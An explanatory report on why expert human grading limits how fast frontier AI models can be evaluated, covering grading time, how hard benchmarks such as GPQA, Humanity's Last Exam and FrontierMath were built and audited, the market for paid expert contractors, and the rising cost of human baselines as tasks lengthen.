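# Expert human grading as a limit on how fast frontier AI can be evaluated

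## What expert grading is and where its time goes

Expert grading means having a person qualified in a field judge an AI model's output. AI developers and outside evaluators use it to find out how well a new model does work that software can't grade. Software can grade plenty of other work, such as the 500 coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which are built from problem reports in open-source Python projects. An answer passes if it satisfies the tests that came with the human developer's fix. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran early-2025 models through all 500 tasks in 62 to 73 minutes on one large machine, or about eight seconds a task, including the model's own work. Grading documents such as legal memos and financial reports takes much longer. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared such documents from models with ones from human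 experts, and each comparison took over an hour on average.

The test suite in the coding case is an *automatic verifier*, a program that decides without human judgement whether an output is correct. A proof checker in mathematics is another. An *unverifiable task* has no automatic verifier, so a person or a model must judge the output. An *expert grader* is a person qualified in the field who judges outputs. Each judgement is an *expert grade*, and evaluators check cheaper scores against these grades. A *model grader*, often called an LLM judge, is an AI model that scores outputs in place of a person. Both kinds of grader may use a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, usually with points.

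*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for software teams, compares three kinds of grader. Programs are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they reject valid answers in unexpected forms. Model graders can handle free-form answers, though their scores vary from run to run and must be calibrated against human grades. Human graders set the standard for the other two, but they are slow and expensive. Anthropic therefore recommends programs where they are adequate, model graders where they are not, and human graders sparingly.

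Whether a task is verifiable depends partly on whether someone has already built a way to check it. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dockerless* that many private and older codebases have no usable test suite, so changes to that code are unverifiable in practice until someone writes the tests. Passing tests also don't show whether code is readable or maintainable, so Anthropic suggests using a rubric alongside them.

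### The steps of an evaluation

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks and a way of scoring them. Evaluators do some steps once per benchmark and repeat others for every model they test.

| Step | How often it recurs | Who sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit experts | Once, and again as graders leave | People |
| Write tasks | Once | Experts |
| Check tasks | Once, plus repairs | Experts |
| Measure a human baseline (optional) | Once | Experts |
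| Run the model | Every model | Machines |
| Grade the outputs | Every model | A program, a model or an expert |
| Settle disagreements | Every model, if experts grade | Experts |

Vetting and training experts takes time on top of finding them. Patwardhan and colleagues put their candidates through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. The experts then write tasks, each with instructions, any files it needs and success criteria. Anthropic's guide considers a task good if two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on an answer. It also advises writing a reference solution, a known good answer that shows the task is solvable and the grader works.

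Checking the tasks takes expert time even when a program does all the later scoring. The original SWE-bench contained unfair tests and vague problem descriptions, so professional software developers screened samples for both faults, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task subset that passed this screening.

That work continues after a benchmark is released. Terminal-Bench tests AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) on technical jobs done on a computer's command line. Its maintainers had to repair some tasks between versions 2.0 and 2.1, and *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) lists the pass rates before and after. One programming task went from 5% to 80%. Another fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. Before the repair, a broken build had left its verifier with nothing to compare answers against, so the verifier had been accepting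 wrong ones.

Anthropic describes a similar case with CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader marked down "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After the fixes, and with a less restrictive software setup around the model, it scored 95%. Someone had to read the tasks and answers closely to find these faults, so automatic scoring still depends on some human reading, which is needed again whenever a new model behaves in a way the test designers did not foresee.

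Some benchmarks also have a *human baseline*, a measurement of how well and how quickly skilled people do the same task. Without one, a score of 60% is hard to interpret. *BetterBench* (2024), which rates the quality of benchmarks, gives full marks on this point only when a benchmark's makers report human performance and explain how they obtained it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers without a baseline to explain why and to justify another point of comparison.

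Baselines take a lot of skilled time. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that the research organisation METR collected 563 attempts from 140 skilled people for HCAST, a suite of 189 software, security and machine-learning tasks. Programs score the HCAST tasks, so none of that effort went into grading. Many attempts also yield no usable completion time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers could use 286 successful attempts out of about 460, and where nobody had succeeded they estimated the task's duration by hand. But a baseline can be reused for every later model, at least as long as the tasks stay the same.

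Running the model is the first step that must be repeated in full, and it can be expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts one evaluation on PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, at about $9,500 with OpenAI's older o1 model, including $1,320 for a model grader. Measuring an agent's reliability requires repeated runs, and eight runs cost eight times as much as one. However, an evaluator with enough money can shorten the wait by renting more machines.

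Grading with an automatic verifier or a model grader adds little time to a run. When Zeng and colleagues trained a coding agent, an attempt took 2,308 seconds on average, and scoring it added between 41 and 180 seconds, depending on which of three automatic methods they used. Most of the work in scoring by tests comes earlier, when engineers rebuild the right software environment for each codebase. With expert graders, the grading takes longer than the attempt. The figures of Patwardhan and colleagues imply that GPT-5 spent four or five minutes on a task, while an expert seeing the task for the first time needed 109 minutes to grade it.

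*Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (2026) gives two reasons for using a model to grade open-ended projects. A model can mark far more submissions than people could, and it can mark new models' work as they appear. The researchers compared its marks with human ones and adjusted its prompts and settings where the two differed, until the overall mark came within 10 per cent of the human total. Human marking was then needed only for the setup. Only fresh human marks can show whether the calibration still holds for a much stronger model, which may make different kinds of mistakes.

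Last, experts disagree with one another. The *agreement rate* is the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict, and on unverifiable tasks it is well below 100%. An evaluator can average the grades, which takes no extra time but leaves the disagreement in the result as noise. If the verdict on a particular output matters, for example because someone will act on it, the graders have to confer or a third has to read the work, which delays the result.

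### Money, throughput and latency

People who call expert grading slow may mean that it costs too much, that too few outputs get graded, or that each verdict arrives too late. *Throughput* is the number of outputs graded per week, and more graders can raise it. *Latency* is the calendar time from an output to its verdict, and more graders reduce it only down to a minimum. Cost depends on the total hours worked, so a hundred experts cost about as much as ten to grade the same outputs, apart from the cost of recruiting and training the extra ninety.

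Automated evaluations illustrate the difference between throughput and latency. *ProgramDistill* (2026) reports a run in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, completed 300 coding tasks in 557 minutes, working on up to 32 at once. A result came out roughly every two minutes, but the average task took 48 minutes from start to verdict. Adding servers could not have made the run shorter than its longest task. Epoch AI's eight seconds per task is also a throughput figure, so individual tasks may have taken longer.

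For expert grading, the calendar time in weeks comes to:

**calendar time = setup + (outputs × gradings per output × hours per grading) / (graders × hours each works per week)**

Setup includes everything in the table down to the human baseline, and it takes almost no time for a second model on the same benchmark. Machine time for the run is usually short enough to leave out. The fraction shrinks as the number of graders grows, but the time after setup can't fall below what the longest single grading and the settling of disputes require. This minimum matters mainly for long tasks. If an output takes 20 hours to judge properly and the expert can spare ten hours a week, the verdict will take two weeks, however many colleagues are free.

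The fraction is also optimistic, since it assumes that every grader is busy until the last output is done. In the *ProgramDistill* run, 300 tasks of 48.2 minutes spread over 32 parallel slots should have taken about 452 minutes but took 557. Some slots were probably empty towards the end while the slowest tasks finished. Expert graders will leave larger gaps than servers do, because they have other work and take holidays.

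An evaluation the size of GDPval, with 220 tasks, three outputs per task from each model and three graders per output, would require 1,980 gradings per model. At 109 minutes each, these would take about 3,600 hours. That estimate is probably somewhat too high, because an expert who already knows a task should grade the next output faster. If 132 graders each worked ten hours a week, grading would take 2.7 weeks per model.

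But those 132 people are not interchangeable, because the 220 tasks come from 44 occupations, five from each, and a nurse cannot grade a lawyer's brief. There are 44 separate queues, each with about 82 hours of work shared among three graders. If the three graders in just one occupation can manage only four hours a week each instead of ten, their queue takes nearly seven weeks, and so does the complete result. An average over all 132 graders would barely show the shortfall. The formula therefore has to be worked out for each field, and the complete result is ready only when the slowest field finishes. Hiring more graders helps only if they belong to that field, which is often slow because it has few qualified people.

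Experts specialise more narrowly than their job titles suggest. *SciPredict* (2026) tests whether models can predict the outcomes of experiments in biology, chemistry and physics. Nearly three quarters of the people in its human baseline held doctorates, but the researchers still matched each person to particular subfields so that a poor result would not only reflect, say, a biologist answering questions outside her speciality.

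*Into the Unknown* (2026) matches the grader to the work as closely as possible. AI models wrote follow-ups to published research papers, and in the validation study the original paper's author judged three of these follow-ups. One question was whether the AI-written paper came anywhere near the original in quality or impact. Recruiting more authors would increase the number of papers judged per month, but each paper would still have only one grader, and its evaluation would have to wait until that person had time to read it.

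Developers have good reason to design evaluations that avoid expert grading. Anthropic's developer documentation recommends many machine-graded questions, even with a slightly weaker signal, over fewer graded by hand. Its guide to evaluations adds that when a stronger model comes out, teams that have evaluations can upgrade in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing. The advice to automate is sound for product teams whose tasks allow it. It helps less with grading a research paper or judging dangerous capabilities, where an automated score may not match what an expert would conclude.

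Which of these steps still run at human speed once evaluators have used every substitute they can trust, and does it matter? A slow step could matter a good deal because it limits how much the whole process can speed up, however fast the other steps become. But it may matter little if expert grades are needed only occasionally, or if the work that depends on them can continue while the experts read.

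## How experts write and check hard tasks

Most makers of hard benchmarks try to get the expert work done in advance. They ask specialists for questions with one short, definite answer, and software then compares each model's answers with the stored *answer key*. The questions must be hard enough for current models to fail, and the key must be right, but audits of the best-known benchmarks have found many faulty questions and wrong keys.

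*ATLAS* (2025), a set of about 800 science problems from Shanghai AI Laboratory, follows a typical procedure. A specialist with doctoral-level training drafts a problem and a worked solution. Software rejects anything too close to published material. Several strong models then attempt the problem ten times, and if they succeed more than 40% of the time, it goes back to its author, who can make it harder or drop it. Three anonymous reviewers from the same field judge the remaining problems, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements. Finally, an AI agent helps check the reasoning behind the author's answer, correct any errors and standardize the answer's format. The difficulty test can't show whether a question is sound, so the benchmark depends on these later steps to catch mistakes.

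### Three ways to build a benchmark

GPQA consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Rein and colleagues built it in 2023 for research on supervising AI, and wanted questions that experts could verify but that outsiders couldn't answer by searching the web. They tested this by giving the questions to other experts in the field and to skilled people outside it. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the outsiders got 34% right after an average of more than half an hour with unrestricted web access. Guessing would have given them 25%. Experts in the right field got 65%, or 74% after excluding errors they recognised in retrospect.

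A subset called GPQA Diamond keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. These stricter criteria excluded more than half of the questions. In an Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads the group's benchmarking team, described GPQA as high-effort and expensive, and said the cross-checking was worth the cost.

Humanity's Last Exam collected its questions through an open call. Its organisers, the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. The $500,000 prize pool comes to $200 per published question, which is very little for graduate-level work, so co-authorship was probably a large part of the appeal. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025)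 reports that nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed.

Contributors first had to test their questions on several models, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with an exact answer advanced only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could advance if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test. Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews, mainly to help its author improve it. In a second round, organisers and trained reviewers chose the final set. The public benchmark has 2,500 questions, about one in five of those that passed the model test. The organisers kept some others as a private test set, so the true acceptance rate was a little higher.

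For FrontierMath, Epoch AI recruited research mathematicians. OpenAI commissioned the problems and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, although Epoch arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 of them. The original benchmark had 350 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Tiers 1 to 3 held 300, from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 held 50 at research level. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours to solve. The model submits a short Python program that returns its answer, and a script checks the result.

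Epoch's pay rates are known only roughly. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, flying buttress, cited job postings that offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality. At those rates, the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 would have cost $90,000 to $300,000 in fees, not counting salaries and reviews. Tier 4 problems required more work. According to Digital Applied (2026), a technology blog, each one took a professor or postdoc several weeks of research. To finish the set, Epoch AI invited several dozen mathematicians to a two-day retreat. It asked each to bring a problem based on a technique from their own research, which they could discuss with colleagues in neighbouring fields.

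### What the audits found

Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, so for many questions the author may have been the only person who had worked out the answer. The organisers later had outside experts examine a sample of 200 questions, removed or revised questions with the kinds of fault the experts found, and had another 200 examined. After question authors had replied to the objections, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set, and with about 18% of its questions in biology, chemistry and health.

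Some of that disagreement comes from gaps in the reviewers' knowledge. In several cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed, and it confirmed the answer. If a single dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the figure for biology, chemistry and health would have been 25% instead of 18%. An audit with one reviewer per question will tend to overstate the error rate, but adding reviewers takes more expert time.

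In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in the benchmark. They accepted only 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions only concerned the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so the share of questions with a scoring problem has to be estimated from models' score gains. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the questions whose wording or answer key had changed and 10 points on the whole benchmark, which implies that such questions make up roughly a quarter of the total. The gains of most of the other models tested imply a similar share. That is well above the organisers' 15.4%, though it includes repairs to notation as well as wrong answers.

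The corrections are open to argument too. One question concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text quickly and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often a model doing both jobs would accept its own drafts. The original key gave a rate below 1, because chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, as the theory predicts, but someone who has run the technique on real hardware could still defend the original. The reviewers also saw answers from leading models as evidence, so some of the models' gains on the corrected questions may come from changes that brought the keys closer to the answers models tend to give.

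FrontierMath had better-paid authors and a more thorough review, but an even higher error rate. Expert mathematicians checked every problem, yet when Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed again, about one problem in 20 needed correction. Epoch AI later put the known, uncorrected errors at 2% in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, and used 10% as a conservative assumption. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

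The corrected version followed a month later, after people had gone through the flags. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. The earlier second reviews had found about an eighth as many errors. Those reviewers were qualified, so they probably missed errors because reading a colleague's solution is a weak way to check it. By 2026 models could solve many of the problems independently, and people had a reason to look again when a model's answer didn't match the key.

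*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes how 49 unpaid mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions in about six weeks, mostly at a three-day workshop in Leipzig in May 2026. Contributors had to write out a full solution after submitting their answer, which exposed mistakes in several cases. AI models then reviewed the questions and flagged 16 possible problems, which led to 12 mostly minor revisions and three removals. The authors corrected four more answers during later test runs, and three of the new answers matched what GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

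### Why hard questions contain so many errors

Testing questions against models selects for mistakes. If the key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly still appears to fail, and the question passes as a hard one. Suppose that a share *e* of submitted questions have a wrong key and that models fail a share *s* of the sound ones. If practically all the faulty questions pass, then their share among the survivors is:

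**e / (e + (1 − e) × s)**

Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong answer keys and models fail 15% of the sound ones. Then 26% of the questions that get past the models are faulty. These numbers are only illustrative, but under them 19% of submissions would get past the models, which is about the share of attempts that did so for Humanity's Last Exam. If stronger models fail only 5% of the sound questions, the faulty share rises to 51%. Each accepted question therefore needs more checking as models improve.

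Scores on the faulty questions fit this account. GPT-5.2 scored 14% on the original versions of the questions that Zhai and colleagues later corrected, compared with 33% on the whole benchmark. Before the audit, those questions would have just looked harder than the rest.

Harder questions are also harder to check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, its problems can take experts weeks to solve, so an independent check would require a second expert from the same narrow field to spend about as long as a solver would. A reviewer who reads the author's solution instead needs much less time, but can easily repeat the author's mistake. In some subjects, reviewers often can't tell whether an answer is correct. Among the questions in Humanity's Last Exam that did not pass the first check by Zhai and colleagues, the reviewers left roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers in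 physics, engineering and the humanities as uncertain. In mathematics they could usually decide, and they judged 37% of the answers wrong.

In FrontierMath, errors were no more common in the research-level problems of Tier 4 than in Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of 50 problems (38%) in Tier 4 and 128 of 300 (43%) in the lower tiers. But it removed seven of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 and only five of the 128 in the lower tiers. Faults in research-level problems seem harder to repair, perhaps because each problem depends on a single delicate construction. Some errors in Tier 4 may also remain undiscovered, since fewer people can find them.

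### Build time and useful life

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Some benchmarks have taken much longer than others to saturate after release.

| Benchmark | Early top score | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 39% (GPT-4, at release) | Saturated by winter 2025 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13% (o3-mini, early 2025, text-only questions) | 40% (Gemini 3 Pro, early 2026), or 48% after corrections |
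| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6% (o4-mini, July 2025) | 98% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, corrected problems) |
| Leipzig questions | 44% (GPT-5.5, May 2026) | 91% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

GPQA lasted about two years, which Burnham considers impressive because it predates today's reasoning models. Epoch now regards it as clearly saturated. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. No model that Zhai and colleagues tested in early 2026 reached 50%, even on the corrected version. Developers have since released several stronger models, so the scores in the table are probably out of date.

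AI models went from solving almost none of FrontierMath's Tier 4 to saturating it in about 14 months. The best model solved 6.3% of it in July 2025 (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*), and GPT-5 Pro later set a record of 13%. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

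The early and late scores come from different versions of the test, so the rise isn't all due to better models. On the original version, correct answers would have lost marks wherever the answer key was wrong, which made the benchmark appear to have more room for improvement than it did. Epoch released the corrected Tier 4 in June 2026, and it lasted only about three months. The mathematicians had spent several weeks on each problem, and Epoch needed at least another month to repair the set.

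The Leipzig questions stopped being useful for testing the best models even sooner. After the first round of tests on 13 May, 41 questions remained unsolved by any model. Repeated attempts and stronger settings reduced that number to two by 2 June, and only one remains unsolved after a further round in September. The rounds differed in models, number of attempts and access to tools, and Stump and colleagues warn that newer models may have seen the questions, or the research behind them, in training. But they conclude that exercises based on published research have reached their limit as a test of the best models, though such questions still distinguish between weaker ones.

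Benchmark makers can build faster by spreading the writing over many people, because each author can work alone. Tom Adamczewski, a research engineer at Epoch, guessed in the podcast that AI tools had doubled his speed, though he noted that people are bad at estimating this. He was building MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rewrite existing programs, and models had mastered many of its early tasks before it was finished. Burnham advises publishing a small trial batch first and abandoning the project if models solve it. He also argues that a benchmark that is saturated on release is still useful, because people learn that models can do the task. That is a fair defence of the money spent, but a saturated benchmark can't rank the next model.

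### What stored answers leave out

Once the answer key exists, testing another model takes almost no expert time. If each of the 50 Tier 4 problems took three 40-hour weeks to write, the full set took about 6,000 hours. Grading an evaluation the size of GDPval by hand takes about 3,600 hours per model, so grading two models would take more expert time than writing all of Tier 4. This comparison is crude because it ignores the later audit of Tier 4 and the work of writing GDPval's tasks. But even a benchmark that lasts only a year will probably test dozens of models, and each one adds to the expert time saved.

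The saving applies only to work that ends in a short answer with one correct form. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an online essay, points out that FrontierMath uses only problems whose answer is a whole number or another concrete expression, such as a matrix. Its author tested the same models, got different results, and suspects that this restriction explains the difference. Mathematicians spend much of their time on proofs, which the Leipzig organisers had to exclude. The organisers also asked for answers that nobody could guess, but several questions had only a few possible answers. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a correct proof.

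Humanity's Last Exam prohibited open-ended and subjective questions for the same reason, and says that a high score would not by itself show that a model can do research. Reducing a legal memo or a research plan to a number loses most of what an expert would judge. The Leipzig rules also excluded unpublished results, although many contributors would have preferred to write about their current research.

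In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Epoch AI notes that most reasoning benchmarks have been text only, quick for experts to do, easy to grade, and within human ability. It recommends giving up at least one of these features. Giving up easy grading means relying on expert graders again. A benchmark can also go beyond human ability by asking questions whose answers nobody knows, which works when a solution is much easier to check than to find. For example, a mathematician might ask for an object with certain properties that no one has managed to construct, and a program can quickly test whether a proposed object has them.

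Epoch launched FrontierMath: Open Problems in July 2026. Each contributor supplies an unsolved problem and a program that checks proposed solutions. This avoids errors in stored answers, although the checking program can have faults. The problems can also be harder than the contributors themselves can solve. However, a failure is hard to interpret because nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is or, in some cases, whether it has a solution.

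Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that even when a program accepts a solution, a mathematician has to confirm it before it counts in the headline results. Epoch chose custom checking programs over Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, partly because no one can predict how much work it would take to translate an unknown solution into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Epoch has since used Lean for a separate set of 68 open problems. Burnham reviews every submission to Open Problems himself, which limits how fast the collection can grow. He thinks the supply of ideas limits it even more, because few problems are interesting, unsolved and checkable by a program, and AI systems weren't yet much help in finding them.

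## The price and supply of experts as tasks grow longer

Evaluators have to find and pay qualified people whether they prepare answers in advance or grade outputs by hand. AI developers buy much of this work through intermediaries, which recruit professionals for short contracts and take a share of what the developer pays. The same professionals also produce training data, so evaluation competes with training for their time.

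### The market for experts

Mercor, one of the largest intermediaries, began in 2023 as a recruitment platform for software engineers. Its first client paid $500 a week for a developer, and Mercor kept about 30%, according to Fortune (2025). It now hires doctors, lawyers, bankers and consultants to write tests and rubrics for AI models. In February 2026 it was paying its contractors over $1.5 million a day, according to Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Business Insider's coverage. Mercor now claims on its website to pay them $4 million a day.

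Most published hourly rates come from job adverts. The table draws on CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*; PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting; and Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article that collects Mercor's own figures.

| Work | Hourly rate | Source |
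|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Psychiatry specialist | up to $350 | CBS News |
| Doctors in general | $110 to $250 | Dagens PS |
| Condensed-matter physicist | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Finance specialists | $60 to $180 | Dagens PS |
| Lawyers in general | $60 to $150 | Dagens PS |
| Software engineer | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Generalist reviewer | $50 | CBS News |
| Average AI trainer, all levels | $31 | Dagens PS |

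The highest rates are upper limits for narrow specialities. Mercor told CBS News that its jobs pay $105 an hour on average, and its other published averages run from $95 to $125. Developers pay more than the experts receive. Dagens PS reports that Mercor's gross revenue reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June. The $4 million a day that Mercor pays experts comes to about $1.5 billion a year. If both figures are right, developers spend roughly $1.40 for every dollar experts receive.

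Vetting is quick and largely automated. Applicants to Mercor talk to an AI interviewer on camera, and a small percentage also have to show their work on a shared screen, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. New hires install time-tracking software, partly because Mercor has caught some contractors using AI to critique AI models. A social worker in Florida said she started her first tasks two weeks after her interview, according to El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*.

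Work can start and stop even faster for people already on the platform. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on these workers, follows a writer whose first project stopped after two days and never resumed. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an induction call 45 minutes after she signed the contract. This arrangement keeps delays short for developers by leaving workers to wait between projects.

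The size of the pool depends on whom the supplier counts, and all the figures here are suppliers' own. Mercor claims more than five million domain experts on its website, its chief executive Brendan Foody says its network has over 100,000 people, and the company told 凤凰网 that about 30,000 work on the platform each week. In *Xpertbench* (2026), ByteDance's rival service claims about 3,000 selected experts, some with only two years of professional experience.

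The weekly number is the most useful one, and it can be checked roughly against the payments. At $105 an hour, $4 million a day buys about 267,000 hours a week, or nine hours each for 30,000 people. A hospital doctor in San Francisco told El Cronista that she works a similar amount for Mercor, about ten hours a week on top of a full-time job. Many experts probably have only this much time available, which matters more as tasks get longer.

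### Is elite judgement scarce?

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that money alone can't produce enough people who can write and judge the hardest test questions. Esposito is chief economist at micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation. The paper uses micro1's data and appears on the company's website. It calls for sustained public investment in evaluation, which would also benefit companies that supply evaluators.

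The argument starts from a model of how much a single test question helps to tell the best AI models apart:

**usefulness = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)**

θ is the difficulty of the question and c is the capability of the best models. The function φ is highest when θ equals c, because a question that all models or no models solve can't be used to rank them. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the question has leaked into training data or how much developers have tuned their models to it. As c rises, evaluators need harder questions. Esposito and Zhang assume that each step in difficulty costs more than the last, because fewer people can write questions at that level. These people need deep knowledge of a field, judgement that can't be reduced to rules, familiarity with how AI models fail, and skill in designing tests. In Esposito and Zhang's view, ten thousand lesser experts can't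 replace a hundred such people.

The rising cost is an assumption of the model, so the case for it depends on pay data from over 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned 15 to 25% more per hour on micro1 than in their main jobs. The top quarter by task difficulty and rarity of credentials earned 35 to 50% more, while people on routine tasks earned almost nothing extra. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, Esposito and Zhang found that the premium was 28 percentage points higher on the hardest quarter of tasks than on the easiest.

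These premiums show that developers value difficult work, but they are smaller than a severe shortage would produce. Contract work is insecure and often comes on top of a full-time job, so people would want extra pay even if suitable experts were plentiful. The premium also depends on how much the main job pays. The social worker in Florida earns as much in 20 hours of AI training as in 40 hours at her job, a premium of 100%, while a doctor quoted by Dagens PS said his hourly pay for AI training matched his medical salary. The data don't show how many people can write frontier-level questions, or whether their rates are rising as models improve.

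The overall supply of experts seems to respond well to demand. Mercor's daily payments more than doubled within months in 2026, while its published average rates stayed in a fairly narrow range, although those rates come from different dates and may cover different groups of workers. Foody told Fast Company that developers want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply. But he has an interest in describing demand as high, and a shortage of that size should push rates up until some buyers drop out.

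The case for scarcity is stronger at the highest levels of expertise. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without micro1's data. A useful question has to defeat current models, have a definite answer, and take a person a reasonable effort to write, and fewer questions meet all three conditions as models approach the limits of human expertise. For example, the mathematician Bogdan Grechuk, who trains models for the data company Surge AI, writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then sees the latest ChatGPT answer them in half an hour (Dagens PS), and a higher hourly rate wouldn't have made those problems harder.

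*On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026), which concerns benchmarks for particular regions, argues that experts with the right judgement exist but can't build a benchmark without skills in machine learning, statistics and software operations. This obstacle may explain some of the shortage. Pairing a specialist with an engineer already overcomes part of it, and better tools could remove it, whereas Esposito and Zhang treat the rare combination of skills as a lasting feature of expertise. On the present evidence, experts are scarce in particular fields and at the research frontier, while ordinary professional judgement is available at a moderate premium.

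### What a longer task costs

Even at constant hourly rates, a human baseline gets more expensive as tasks grow longer:

**baseline cost = tasks × people per task × hours per task × hourly rate**

Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work. An estimate published in early 2026 uses this example and puts the expected cost of these human baselines alone at more than a million dollars.

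At Mercor's average of $105 an hour, the experts' pay would be only $336,000. An intermediary's share would raise that to about $460,000. Some attempts will also fail. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, excluding the shortest tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. If the same share failed here, and the failures took as long as the successes, the total would be about $900,000. With specialists at $150 an hour it would exceed $1 million, so the estimate doesn't depend on unusually high rates.

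Tasks have to grow longer because models saturate the shorter ones. METR measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The table assumes a doubling every four months, with 50 tasks, two people per task and the same pay throughout.

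| Months after the first set | Hours per task | Total hours | Cost | Weeks per attempt at ten hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 3,200 | $1 million | 3 |
| 4 | 64 | 6,400 | $2 million | 6 |
| 8 | 128 | 12,800 | $4 million | 13 |
| 12 | 256 | 25,600 | $8 million | 26 |
| 24 | 2,048 | 204,800 | $64 million | 205 |

The bill after one year depends heavily on the doubling time. It would be about $3.6 million at METR's slowest rate and $17 million at its fastest.

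For a large developer, time may become a problem before money does. Mercor's experts together earn a million dollars every six hours. But someone with ten spare hours a week needs half a year to attempt a 256-hour task, and by then the models' time horizon has more than doubled. Full-time experts would need six or seven weeks, and evaluators would have to hire them away from their jobs. At 2,048 hours, even a full-time attempt takes about a year. More people can attempt different tasks in parallel, but they can't share one attempt without changing what it measures. An expert also can't repeat a task to provide a second timing, because METR wants people who know the field but have no prior context on the task.

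### How METR measures long tasks

METR has estimated, rather than measured, how long most of its longest tasks take humans. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had measured human times, compared with six of the 14 in the old suite. The measured share of long tasks fell from 43% to 16% just as those tasks became the most important for evaluating the best models.

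Estimating how long tasks take people saves a lot of expert time, but it adds error that the published ranges may not reflect. Time Horizon 1.1 put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. METR calculates such ranges by resampling tasks and runs, which can't show whether the estimators generally judged long tasks to be longer or shorter than they are. If people would finish those tasks in half the estimated time, METR would be overstating the horizons of models that succeed at them.

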